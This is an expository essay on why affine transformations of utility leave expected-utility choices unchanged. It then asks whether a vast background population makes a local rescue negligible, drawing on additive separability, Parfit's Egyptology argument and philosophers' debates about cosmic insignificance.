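# Affine invariance of expected utility, and whether a larger world makes local choices negligible

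## Utilities, gambles and what the numbers mean

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when one does not know what will happen. In it, an agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The numbers are partly arbitrary, because adding the same constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change which option is best. Decision theorists call this property affine invariance.

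The property bears on the worry that a larger world makes local choices negligible. Suppose a woman on her way to save five lives learns that the universe holds 10^20 others, none of which her rescue will affect. The five lives, which had been most of what she was considering, now look like one part in twenty billion billion, and she wonders whether the rescue matters as much as she thought.

The figure of 10^20 is realistic. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, estimated how many creatures with welfare have lived on Earth. They took 10^11 wild mammals alive at a time, assumed that one in ten dies each year, and multiplied by the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, which gives 6.6 × 10^17. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20. They regard both numbers as conservative.

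Whether the discovery should change anything for the rescuer depends partly on what utilities are and partly on how the value of a whole world depends on the value of its parts.

### Outcomes, gambles and expected utility

An outcome is a description of how things turn out, complete in every respect that the agent cares about. A gamble (decision theorists also say "lottery") is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to one. Its expected utility is

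E[U] = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + … + pₙU(oₙ),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome oᵢ and U(oᵢ) is its utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

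The order of the three outcomes is not enough to decide whether to take the umbrella. Utilities of 2, 4 and 8 rank the outcomes the same way as 0, 5 and 10, but they make it better to leave the umbrella at home, with an expected utility of 4.4 compared with 4 for taking it. The choice therefore also depends on the gaps between utilities, which the agent's attitudes must somehow determine.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using gambles to assign utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The chance of Cardiff in a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is varied until the traveller finds the gamble exactly as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the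 way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4. Both sets of numbers represent the same attitudes, and the formula u′ = 4u + 1 converts the first into the second.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The method presupposes that the traveller values a gamble at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in 1944, worked out which patterns of preference make this true. They needed four axioms:

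- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays so when one mixes each of them with the same chance of the same third prize.

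They proved that an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles exactly as the agent does. They also proved that this function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that if U is one such function, the only others are those of the form aU + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number.

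Critics have disputed the axioms. Continuity seems to fail for people who say that no chance of death, however small, is worth $10. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a case in which many people's choices violate independence. In one version, there are a hundred numbered tickets, and many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble that pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 tickets and $2,400 on the other 66. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch and take the chance of $2,500. This violates independence because the change affects only tickets on which the two options pay the same. People still dispute whether the switch is irrational, but the rescuer's puzzle does not depend on the answer, because it arises for someone who accepts all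 four axioms.

The mathematics of the theorem is also compatible with different views of what utilities measure. Most decision theorists now take them to measure an agent's preferences. The philosopher John Broome takes them to measure how objectively good outcomes are compared with one another, which suits questions about which of two worlds is better.

### Why a change of labels changes nothing else

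One half of the uniqueness claim takes two lines to prove:

E[aU + b] = Σpᵢ(aUᵢ + b) = aΣpᵢUᵢ + bΣpᵢ = aE[U] + b, since the probabilities sum to one.

If gamble G has a higher E[U] than gamble H, it also has a higher aE[U] + b, since a is positive.

U and aU + b describe the same preferences, so switching between them only changes the labels. This property is called representation invariance. In the umbrella case, doubling every utility and adding 3 leaves the preferred choice unchanged, but the numbers that keep only the order of the outcomes reverse it.

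| | U | 2U + 3 | Same order, different gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Dry, carrying the umbrella | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Dry, hands free | 10 | 23 | 8 |
| Expected utility of taking it | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 4 | 11 | 4.4 |

A constant added to a utility function must be added to every outcome, including unstated ones. *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* (Liron, 2016) describes an apparent counterexample. Vanilla ice cream has utility 3 and chocolate 8, so a 50% chance of chocolate (worth 4) beats vanilla for certain (worth 3). Adding 4 to both flavours seems to reverse the preference, with certain vanilla worth 7 and the gamble 6. But the gamble has a second outcome, no ice cream, whose utility must also rise, from 0 to 4. The gamble is then worth 8, still one more than vanilla.

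Rast (2024) makes the same mistake in *Does “Better Than” Have a Common Scale?*, which considers two equally good outcomes with probabilities 0.1 and 0.7. Both have utility 0 on one scale and 32 on another. Rast multiplies utility by probability, gets 0 and 0 on the first scale but 3.2 and 22.4 on the second, and infers that expected utility requires a scale with a fixed zero. The calculation omits the outcomes that occur with the remaining probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. If these also have utility 0 on the first scale, they have utility 32 on the second, where both gambles then have an expected utility of 32.

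The other half of the uniqueness claim is that no other transformation will do. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, gives a short proof. Suppose that U and V both rank all gambles correctly by their expected values. Take an outcome x that is better than an outcome y, and any outcome z in between. On the U scale, z lies some fraction λ of the way from y to x. So z is exactly as good as a gamble that yields x with probability λ and y otherwise. V ranks gambles in the same way, which means that V(z) must lie the same fraction λ of the way from V(y) to V(x). Hence V = aU + b, with

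a = [V(x) − V(y)] / [U(x) − U(y)] and b = V(y) − aU(y).

The numerator and denominator are both positive because x is better than y, so a is positive. The same argument works for an outcome z better than x, except that x is now the middle outcome. If z is worse than y, the middle outcome is y.

Any increasing function can be applied to the expected utilities after averaging without changing the order of the gambles, but applying a curved function to the utilities of the outcomes before averaging can change it. Squaring the walker's 0, 5 and 10 gives 0, 25 and 100, and leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher average, 40 against 25.

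### Temperatures and percentages

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) classified scales by the transformations that preserve the information in them. Values on an interval scale can be multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by adding a constant, so the scale's zero is a convention. Values on a ratio scale, such as length or weight, can only be multiplied by a positive constant, so zero is fixed and "twice as much" has a meaning. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) classified cardinal utility, the kind that von Neumann and Morgenstern constructed, as an interval scale, like ordinary temperature.

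A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius looks like a doubling. In Fahrenheit the same rise goes from 50 to 68, which is an increase of 36%. Neither figure is a fact about the weather. Now let the temperature rise again, from 20 to 25 degrees Celsius, which is 68 to 77 in Fahrenheit. The first rise was twice as large as the second on both scales, 10 degrees against 5 in Celsius and 18 against 9 in Fahrenheit. The reason is that b drops out when one subtracts, and a drops out when one then divides:

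[(aU(x) + b) − (aU(y) + b)] / [(aU(z) + b) − (aU(w) + b)] = [U(x) − U(y)] / [U(z) − U(w)].

So changing the zero point and unit of a utility scale can change the ratio of two utilities, but not the ratio of two differences in utility. Stevens noted a parallel in the measurement of time. Dates, like utilities, lie on an interval scale, and it makes no sense to say that the year 2000 was twice the year 1000. Periods of time, like differences in utility, lie on a ratio scale, so one period can be twice as long as another.

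This rules out one way of stating the rescuer's worry. Suppose someone tells her that a choice will raise total utility from 100,000 to 100,001, an increase of 0.001%. Subtracting 99,999 from every utility changes only the labels, but the same choice then raises total utility from 1 to 2, an increase of 100%. Subtracting 100,001 instead makes the change go from −1 to 0, which is −100% by the usual formula. On an interval scale, it is meaningful to say that one choice makes five times as much difference as another, but not that a choice alters total utility by 0.001%.

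In ethics, however, a zero point often comes from outside the theorem. One candidate is a life that is exactly neutral for the person who lives it. Tarsney and Thomas assume that welfare lies on a ratio scale. On that assumption, the benefits of one rescue are a definite, very small fraction of the total welfare of 10^20 lives, so the rescuer's percentage is meaningful. We can't tell from facts about scales whether a small percentage is a reason to care less.

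### Background, foreground and additive separability

Another reason representation invariance cannot settle the rescuer's case is that changing labels does not change the world, whereas she has learned that the world contains far more than she thought. Her new estimate of its value may differ from the old one by an amount that is not constant. To determine when it does, we need to name the parts of the world and state a condition on how their values combine.

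The background is everything of value that is the same whichever option she chooses, and the foreground is the part that differs. Suppose each of the five people will have a lifetime welfare of 80 if she rescues them and 30 if she does not. Then the foreground is five lives at either 80 or 30, and the background is the other 10^20 lives.

Tarsney and Thomas make this exact for populations. For each level of welfare, they count the individuals at that level under each option and take the smallest count. Together, these smallest counts make up the background. The definition ignores who the individuals are. Suppose two policies would each lead to the birth of a million children, with no child in common. Under one policy, 900,000 have welfare 50 and the rest have 40; under the other, 900,000 have 50 and the rest have 60. The 900,000 lives at level 50 are background, although different children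 would live them. The background also depends on which options are available. Animals that died millions of years ago belong to it in every choice that anyone now faces, but future generations belong to it only in some choices.

Additive separability is the condition that the value of a world is the sum of values contributed independently by its parts. Where the parts are individual lives, this means that

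V = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ),

where wᵢ is the welfare of individual i and the function f converts it into a contribution to the value of the world. Total utilitarianism takes f(w) = w. Critical-level utilitarianism, on which each life adds its welfare minus a fixed threshold c, takes f(w) = w − c. Average utilitarianism, the view that the value of a world is the average welfare of everyone in it, does not fit the formula.

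Adding one person with welfare 3 to a world of three people with welfare 2, 3 and 7 raises the total by 3 and lowers the average from 4 to 3.75. On the critical-level view with c = 1, value rises by 2. Adding the same person to a world of three people who all have welfare 2 raises the total and the critical-level value by the same amounts, but it raises the average from 2 to 2.25. The new life's contribution depends on who else exists if we use the average view, but not if we use the additive views. A common background therefore doesn't affect any comparison on the additive views.

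Additive separability and the independence axiom are easy to confuse because under both an agent ignores what the options share. In the independence axiom, the options share a prize that the agent might get instead of A or B, like the prize on the 66 tickets in Allais's case, while in additive separability they share a part of the world that exists alongside whatever the agent brings about, like the 10^20 lives. An agent can accept the axiom without accepting additive separability. For example, an agent who always maximises the expected value of average welfare satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but will add the person with welfare 3 to one of those two small worlds and refuse to add them to the other.

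## Why a common background cancels

Adding something of value to the world differs from adding a constant to a utility function, and it can change what some expected-utility maximisers choose. Background independence is the condition that adding the same background to every option never changes their ranking.

An agent whose utility is the natural logarithm of the total value in the world, U = ln T, can either add 5 units of value for certain or take a one-half chance of adding 12 and otherwise add nothing. Let B be the number of units in the rest of the world. If B is 10, the certain option has a utility of ln 15, or 2.708, and the gamble has an expected utility of ½ ln 22 + ½ ln 10, or 2.697, so she takes the 5 units. If B is 100, the certain option has a utility of 4.654 and the gamble 4.662, so she gambles. She switches when B passes 12.5, where (B + 5)² = B(B + 12). Relabelling her utilities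 as 3 ln T + 7 would change neither choice. She has representation invariance, like everyone who maximises expected utility, but she lacks background independence because her choice depends on B.

Adding a background to the world is easy to confuse with relabelling utility because the two sometimes involve the same arithmetic. For an agent whose utility is simply T, a background of B units raises the utility of every outcome by B, exactly as a relabelling with a = 1 and b = B would. For the logarithmic agent, the background also changes the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. With a background of 10 units, going from no gain to a gain of 5 raises her utility by more than going from 5 to 12 (0.405 against 0.383). With 100 units, the first step raises it by less than the second (0.049 against 0.065). No relabelling can do this, because relabelling preserves the ratios of differences.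 Exponential functions such as −e^(−T) are the only smooth curved functions of a total that rank gambles the same way whatever fixed amount is added to the world. For these functions, the addition multiplies every utility by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

### The derivation

Suppose now that utility is a sum, U = B + x, where B is the value of the background and x is the value of the foreground. Write x₁ for the foreground under the first option and x₂ for the foreground under the second. The difference in expected utility between the options is

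E[B + x₁] − E[B + x₂] = E[B] + E[x₁] − E[B] − E[x₂] = E[x₁] − E[x₂].

B has dropped out, so its size cannot affect which option is better or by how much.

Suppose the rescuer can either save 5 people for certain or take a one-half chance of saving 12, with no one saved otherwise. Each person saved counts as one unit of value. On the earlier figures, a rescue gives someone a lifetime welfare of 80 instead of 30, so one unit is f(80) − f(30). This is 50 points of welfare under total utilitarianism, and also under critical-level utilitarianism, because the threshold c cancels: (80 − c) − (30 − c) = 50.

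| | B = 0 | B = 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Save 5 for certain | 5 | 10^20 + 5 |
| One-half chance of saving 12 | 6 | 10^20 + 6 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The gamble is better by one life in expectation, whether the rest of the world is empty or contains 10^20 units of value. The rescuer does not need to know which, because the difference in the last row is still 1 even if her estimate of B is wrong by a factor of a million.

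### When the background is uncertain

Nobody knows how much value the rest of the universe contains, so B is a random quantity. The derivation still works, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the quantities are correlated.

Suppose a coin has already landed, unseen, and the rest of the world contains 100 units of value if the coin landed heads and none if it landed tails. The same coin decides the rescuer's gamble. If the gamble succeeds on heads, the world ends up with 112 units or 0, an average of 56. If it succeeds on tails, the world ends up with 100 units or 12, also an average of 56. Saving 5 people for certain gives 105 or 5, an average of 55. The gamble is better by 1 unit on average whether it succeeds on heads or tails, as it was when B was fixed.

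Correlation with the background does affect how widely the total is spread. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* gives a simple case in which one unit of value already depends on a coin landing heads. Betting a second unit on heads produces a total of 2 or 0, while betting it on tails produces a total of 1 for certain. An agent who dislikes risk in the total will prefer to bet on tails, although the two bets would look identical without the background. An agent who maximises the expected total is indifferent between them either way.

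The cancellation requires that the choice not change the distribution of B, since E[B] might otherwise differ between the options. It also requires that E[B] be finite, because ∞ − ∞ is undefined.

### The same mistake on a computer

A computer can get the comparison wrong if it adds before it subtracts. Many programs store numbers in double precision, a format that keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. The numbers that fit this format lie further apart as they get larger. Between 2^66 and 2^67, a range that includes 10^20, neighbouring numbers are 2^14 = 16,384 apart. The computer rounds every result to the nearest number that fits, so 10^20 + 5 and 10^20 + 8,000 both come out as exactly 10^20.

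A program that calculates the whole value of each option before comparing them will therefore report a tie between saving 5 people for certain and a one-half chance of saving 12, and also between saving 5 people and saving nobody. The order of operations matters because (10^20 + 5) − 10^20 gives 0, while (10^20 − 10^20) + 5 gives 5. Removing the common term first avoids the error, and so does exact integer arithmetic, which keeps every digit. Someone who tries to picture two worlds of 10^20 lives and judge which is better is likely to find a tie for a similar reason.

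### Parfit's Egyptology argument

The cancellation depends on the premise that utility is a sum of background and foreground. Parfit gave a well-known argument for this premise in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), while attacking average utilitarianism. On that view, the better the lives of the ancient Egyptians were, the more likely it is that a child born today would lower the average and so make the world worse. Parfit objected that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

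Parfit argued that averaging only over present and future people would not save the view, because the decision would then depend on the quality of life in the distant future, which seems just as irrelevant.

The logarithmic agent has a similar problem with gambles. She should save 5 people for certain if the rest of the world contains less than 12.5 units of value, and gamble on saving 12 if it contains more. Her choice can therefore depend on whether ancient Egypt contributed 2 units or 90, and if she doesn't know which, she has a reason to research ancient Egypt before deciding.

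Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, tries to keep averages while avoiding the objection. Grill proposes averaging the lifetime welfare of people born in the same period, such as a year, and then adding up the averages for all periods. The ancient Egyptians then have no bearing on births today. But Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, point out that the Egyptians would still have a bearing on births in ancient Mesoamerica, even though nobody could cross the ocean between them. If animals count as well, a couple expecting to have a happy child might have reason to avoid a year in which cicadas hatch, because the child would make less difference to that year's average.

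Tarsney and colleagues also show that Grill's view can favour a change that is worse for everyone. Suppose two people with welfare 10 and 6 are born in one period, and one person with welfare 2 is born in the next. The averages are 8 and 2, which add up to 10. Now suppose the person with welfare 6 is born in the second period instead, and everyone's welfare is 1 lower. The first period then has one person at 9, and the second has two people at 5 and 1, so the averages are 9 and 3. Their sum has risen to 12, although the same three people exist and all are worse off.

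Grill accepts part of the intuition behind separability. Grill finds it implausible that improving an existing person's life would have half the value we thought it had if the present population turned out to be twice as large as we thought, and admits that this is a problem for the sum of averages. Grill does think that a doubled population could halve the value of a benefit to someone who will be born in 2207. But the rescuer's five people are alive now, so even Grill, who defends averaging, would find it implausible that their rescue is worth less because the population is larger.

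### From separability to a sum

The Egyptology argument supports separability, the condition that if world X is better than world Y, then X together with Z is better than Y together with Z, for any Z. Additive separability is stronger because, according to Tarsney and Thomas, its formula also makes every pair of worlds comparable and rules out goods so great that no number of smaller goods could outweigh them.

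With a few further assumptions, separability leads to the formula. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, sketches a proof that goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu. Imagine three planets, each of which can be in various states, and suppose that the ranking of states on any one or two of them never depends on the rest. The proof constructs a unit of value that is the same on all three:

1. Pick any state of each planet and label it 0, so that the starting world is (0, 0, 0). Pick a better state of planet 1 and label it 1.
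2. Find the state of planet 2 that would be an equally large improvement, so that (0, 1, 0) is exactly as good as (1, 0, 0), and label it 1. By separability, the two improvements match whatever state planet 3 is in.
3. Label as 2 the state of planet 2 for which (0, 2, 0) is exactly as good as (1, 1, 0), and continue in this way. Do the same for planet 3.
4. Extend the scale on planet 1 by using the step from 0 to 1 on planet 2 as the unit.

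One can now move a unit from any planet to another without making the world better or worse. To compare (3, 4, 2) with (1, 5, 9), move one unit in the second world from planet 2 to planet 3, which gives (1, 4, 10), and then eight units from planet 3 to planet 1, which gives (9, 4, 2). This is better than (3, 4, 2), because the two differ only on planet 1, where it has 9 units instead of 3. So the second world, whose total is 15 against 9, is better than the first, and the same procedure shows that the world with the larger total is better in any pair.

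The proof assumes continuity, so that a state of exactly the right value always exists. It also assumes that every world has the same planets, whereas populations differ in size. *Separability in Population Ethics* (2022) by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, which Wilkinson cites, gives a result for populations of different sizes. The result assumes that value depends only on welfare, that it does not matter who has which level of welfare, and that a world containing only one person is better when that person is better off. If the range of possible worlds is wide enough, separability then implies that the value of a world is a sum.

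But these results concern worlds whose contents are known. The logarithmic agent ranks all such worlds as a total utilitarian does, because ln T increases with T. Her ranking is separable, but she still changes her mind about the gamble when the background grows. For the background to cancel, the sum itself has to be the utility function whose expectation she maximises, and this requires a further argument.

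Suppose that whatever you learned about the background, you would face the same two gambles with some constant added to every outcome, and you would prefer the first. Wilkinson argues that you should then prefer the first even without learning anything about the background. This extends background independence from known backgrounds to uncertain ones, provided that they are uncorrelated with the gambles. Wilkinson assumes that a known constant makes no difference, though it does make a difference to the logarithmic agent. Wilkinson's reason is that differences in value, meaning how much better one outcome is than another, are more fundamental than amounts of value.

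Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, reach a similar conclusion from different premises. One premise is that an option is better if it turns out better in every possible state of the world. Combined with a dominance condition for individuals and some other axioms, this implies that one should rank options by expected total welfare, which adds across people and across states of the world. The logarithmic agent has to reject at least one of the axioms.

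### Organic unities and equality

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. Moore thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, as does mere consciousness, but that a person's consciousness of a beautiful object has great value.

A defender of additive separability can reply by choosing larger parts. If the parts are whole lives, any value that comes from combining an object with the experience of it falls within one life. Using lives also avoids a problem with using times. The Global Priorities Institute's *Population, separability, and discounting*, a seminar abstract, notes that treating times as the separate parts makes it hard to account for the value of extending people's lives. Within a single year, keeping an old person alive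 and replacing them with someone new both result in one person being alive. But if the whole world is treated as a single part, additive separability becomes true of every view and therefore empty.

The parts whose values are added need not be small. In the formula U = B + x, the term x can be any valuation of the foreground, including one that gives weight to friendships among the five people or to how fairly they share what they have. The cancellation fails only if value depends on how the foreground and background combine. For example, suppose the five are the last speakers of a language on Earth, and part of the value of saving them is that the language survives. That part of the value is smaller if people in a distant galaxy also speak the language, but 10^20 people who do not speak the language would not reduce it at all.

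Concern for equality is a more general challenge. If inequality is bad in itself, the value of raising five people from 30 to 80 depends on how everyone else is doing. Raising them reduces inequality if the other 10^20 people are all at 80 and creates inequality if they are all at 30. An egalitarian who cares about the whole universe therefore cannot ignore the background.

One response is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Tarsney and Thomas represent it by the additive formula with a function f that rises more and more slowly as welfare increases. If f is the square root, raising someone from 16 to 25 adds 1 to the value of the world, and so does raising someone from 64 to 81, so a gain of 9 points for the worse-off person counts as much as a gain of 17 for the better-off person. Neither calculation depends on anyone else's welfare, so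 the background still cancels. This will satisfy people whose concern is for the badly off, but not those who think that the gap between people is itself bad.

Parfit questioned whether such gaps matter between people who have no connection to one another. He imagined the world before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, with a well-off population on one side and people whose lives are worse, but still worth living, on the other. Neither group knows the other exists. Parfit denied that the world would be better if the worse-off group had never lived, even though there would then be no inequality.

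An egalitarian can accept this and object only to inequality between people who have some significant relationship, such as trading with each other or belonging to the same political community. Tarsney and colleagues think this view violates separability but escapes the Egyptology objection, because a child's own community does seem relevant to whether it would be good for the child to be born. So they do not claim that the objection commits anyone to separability between all pairs of people. The rescuer does not need separability that broad either, because the 10^20 people she has learned about do not trade with the five or share a community with them.

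## The argument from a vast universe to insignificance

The rescuer may accept that the other 10^20 lives cancel and still feel that her rescue has shrunk. Her reasoning might run as follows:

1. The total value of the world is enormous.
2. My choice changes only a minute share of that total.
3. Whatever changes only a minute share of the total is negligible.
4. What is negligible gives me no reason to act.

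It would follow that she has no reason to save the five people.

The first two premises are reasonable in her case, at least if welfare has a fixed zero. If the 10^20 others have an average welfare of 50, their total welfare is 5 × 10^21. Raising five people from 30 to 80 adds 250, which is one part in 2 × 10^19. But if good and bad lives elsewhere nearly balanced, the total could be 500, and the rescue would raise it by half, although the world would be just as vast.

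### From a share to a reason

The word "negligible" can mean "very small as a share of the total" or "not worth acting on". With the first meaning, premise 3 is trivially true, but premise 4 assumes that a small share gives no reason to act. With the second, premise 4 is trivially true, but premise 3 relies on the same assumption. Either way, the argument infers the strength of a reason from the size of a share without justification.

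The cancellation result rules out this step for anyone whose utility is a sum over the parts of the world, because the rescue adds 250 points of welfare whatever the rest of the world contains. The rescue's share of total welfare falls as the world grows only because the same 250 points are divided by a larger number. Someone with logarithmic utility would value each gain roughly by its share of the total, but would still prefer saving five people to saving none.

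Measuring in shares does not change which rescue is better. Saving 12 people would add 600 points instead of 250, which is 2.4 times as much whether one counts in points or in fractions of 5 × 10^21. To affect what she should do, the argument needs a cut-off below which a share counts for nothing. But if 10^20 people could each raise one other person's welfare from 30 to 80, and all declined because the share fell below the cut-off, each refusal would count as no loss, yet total welfare would be 3 × 10^21 instead of 8 × 10^21.

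The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) discussed the same pattern of reasoning on a smaller scale. He considered the argument that overpopulation is so large a problem that one couple's decision to have another child makes no important difference. Glover called the mistake a "size illusion", according to Pomona College's lecture notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019). The notes give the example of famine aid, where one donor's gift will not end the famine but will still feed some people.

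Glover also showed the problem with setting a cut-off below which harms don't count. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred baked beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the difference any one bandit makes, but the villagers go as hungry as before.

James Lenman used a related argument against consequentialism, the view that one should do whatever has the best consequences. Saving a life has unforeseeable effects on the distant future, which may be far larger than the value of the life. Lenman inferred that a consequentialist's reason to save it must be extremely weak. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *consequentialism and cluelessness*, replies that saving a life is very important in absolute terms and asks why the relative stakes should matter. Lenman's case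 is harder than the rescuer's because the unforeseeable effects depend on what one does, so they are not part of the background.

### Nagel, Williams and Ramsey

Thomas Nagel wrote in 1971 that thinking about how small and short-lived we are seems closely connected with the sense that life is meaningless, but that it isn't clear how. He asked whether a life that is absurd at seventy years wouldn't be infinitely absurd if it lasted forever, and he didn't see why our lives would be any less absurd if we were large enough to fill the universe. Nagel thought our lives are absurd because we take them seriously but can also step back and find that nothing ultimately justifies doing so, which could happen in a universe of any size.

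In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams (2006) denied that there is a cosmic standard for us to fall short of. He observed that Renaissance writers who celebrated humanity and Protestants who thought it wretched both assumed that human beings have a definite importance in the scheme of things. Someone who thinks our importance is vanishingly small makes the same assumption, which Williams thought was a relic of religious belief. Without it, our activities can be important only from our own point of view. A later paper, *Can Lives Be Seen as Meaningful Within the Cosmic Context?*, disagrees with a similar claim of Nagel's and holds that we do have standards to apply in the cosmic context.

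The rescuer could agree with Williams and still be worried. She is comparing the welfare of five people with that of 10^20 others, which doesn't require supposing that the cosmos has a point of view.

Frank Ramsey, who had the idea of using gambles to assign utilities, discussed whether the size of the universe makes people insignificant in a 1925 paper for the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society. Mellor's *Better than the Stars* (1978) quotes the passage. Ramsey did not feel humble before the heavens because, however large the stars are, "they cannot think or love". He took no credit for weighing nearly seventeen stone (108 kilograms). He pictured the world with human beings in the foreground and stars as small as threepenny bits. His foreground includes people whom nobody can help any more, so it is wider than the group of people a choice can affect.

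Russell (1959) quotes more of the passage in *My Philosophical Development*, and there Ramsey treats time in the same way. Ramsey says that the world will cool and everything will die, but that the present value of this distant event, "at compound discount", is almost nothing. At 3% a year, a loss 1,000 years from now counts for about one seven-trillionth of the same loss today. Philosophers dispute whether later goods should count for less just because they are later. But Ramsey also says that the present is no less valuable because the future will be blank, and that claim does not depend on discounting. If nobody can prevent the blank future, it is part of the background, the same whatever we do now.

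Bertrand Russell felt very differently. He was happier thinking about the nebula in Andromeda than about Genghis Khan, and he said there was no arguing about such feelings.

### Value and significance

In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2013) thinks we can argue about whether the feeling of insignificance is correct. He first separates the feeling from doubts about whether anything is objectively valuable. If science rules out objective value, it would do so even in a universe the size of a matchbox, and if objective value exists, it exists in an infinite universe too. People who think value comes from human attitudes can still ask how much of it there is elsewhere, just as people who think mathematics is a human creation can calculate the age of the universe.

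Kahane then argues that size has no bearing on intrinsic value, the value something has because of its own properties. If pain is bad because of how it feels, an equally intense pain is just as bad for Gulliver as for a Lilliputian, and just as bad in an infinite universe as in a tiny one. Some things may be valuable for their own sake partly because of how they relate to other things. It is therefore logically possible that a larger universe makes a life less valuable, but Kahane sees no reason to believe that it does.

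Kahane distinguishes significance from value. On his account, something is significant if it has or brings about enough value to make a real difference, and it then merits attention and concern. How much attention it merits depends on what else is in view. Someone who witnesses a terrible tragedy should not fret about a stain on their suit, although the stain is as bad as it was before. An accident that fills several pages of a local newspaper may get a footnote in a history of the county and no mention in a history of England. Kahane thinks people feel insignificant because they imagine looking at the whole universe at once and suppose that hardly any attention would be left for them.

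But most of the universe contains nothing that competes for attention. A person in agony can go unnoticed among rows of fellow sufferers, but if they are alone, it makes no difference whether they cry out in a closet or a vast empty hall. The philosopher Iskra Fileva similarly argues in *Is it hubris to think we matter?* that saying something matters less than we thought normally implies that something else matters more. Friendship may matter more than possessions, for instance, but an exploding star in a lifeless galaxy does not matter more than people and animals.

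Kahane concludes that our cosmic significance depends on whether we are alone. If the only sentient beings are on Earth, then Earth contains all or nearly all the value there is. If humans also have much more value than other animals, as Kahane thinks most people believe, then humanity is immensely significant. Its rarity would increase its value further, as the rarity of a broken antique statue does. If there is intelligent life on many other planets, humanity is much less significant. Individuals are insignificant in both cases, because each of us already shares the Earth with billions of other people.

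This will not comfort the rescuer, since she has learned of 10^20 other lives rather than 10^20 empty galaxies. By Kahane's standard, her five people are insignificant on the cosmic scale, but the value of rescuing them has not changed. Danaher (2013) points out in *Are we cosmically insignificant?* that Kahane does not challenge the view that scale has little effect on value, which Danaher shares with Nagel.

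A person has limited attention, so 10^20 lives could each get almost none of it, but an observer with unlimited attention could give every one of them as much concern as a parent gives a child. Kahane notes that each life would still receive a smaller share of the observer's total concern, but each would receive as much concern as if it were the only one.

### Causal power

The philosopher Nick Hughes (2017) thinks Kahane has misidentified what troubles people. In *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, he points out that writers who express a feeling of insignificance describe the size and age of the universe and do not mention other civilisations. His own feeling, if anything, gets worse when he imagines a barren universe.

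Hughes suggests that we are dismayed by our lack of causal power. Something can be causally significant without affecting anything of value, like a body of warm air that turns a storm into a hurricane over uninhabited land. Hughes thinks we would no longer feel insignificant if we could steer distant galaxies to suit our purposes. This explanation fits Russell's remark that life and experience are "causally of little importance" from a cosmic point of view.

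In a later paper, *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, Kahane replies with an imaginary machine that changes the orbits of planets in faraway galaxies. No life exists on these planets or ever could, so moving them makes nothing better or worse. The machine would give us enormous causal reach, but Kahane doubts that anyone who thought about it for a moment would feel more important for having used it. On this view, Hughes's example of steering galaxies is persuasive because we would use such power to achieve things we value.

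Kahane proposes instead that a thing's importance within a domain depends on how much it affects the domain's overall intrinsic value, compared with other things in the domain. If nothing outside the Earth has intrinsic value, life on Earth determines the value of the whole universe, and nothing could be more important on the cosmic scale.

David Benatar objects that nothing we do on Earth has any effect beyond it, and infers that life on Earth has no import beyond it either. Kahane answers that a part can change the value of a whole without affecting the other parts. If a pleasant life ends with a period of extreme suffering, the life as a whole is much worse, even though the suffering has no effect on the earlier years. Kahane also thinks that Franz Kafka would still have been an extraordinarily important writer if Max Brod had burned the manuscripts as Kafka asked, although nobody would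 have known. This example is weaker than the first, because one could say that the unread books would have been great without being important.

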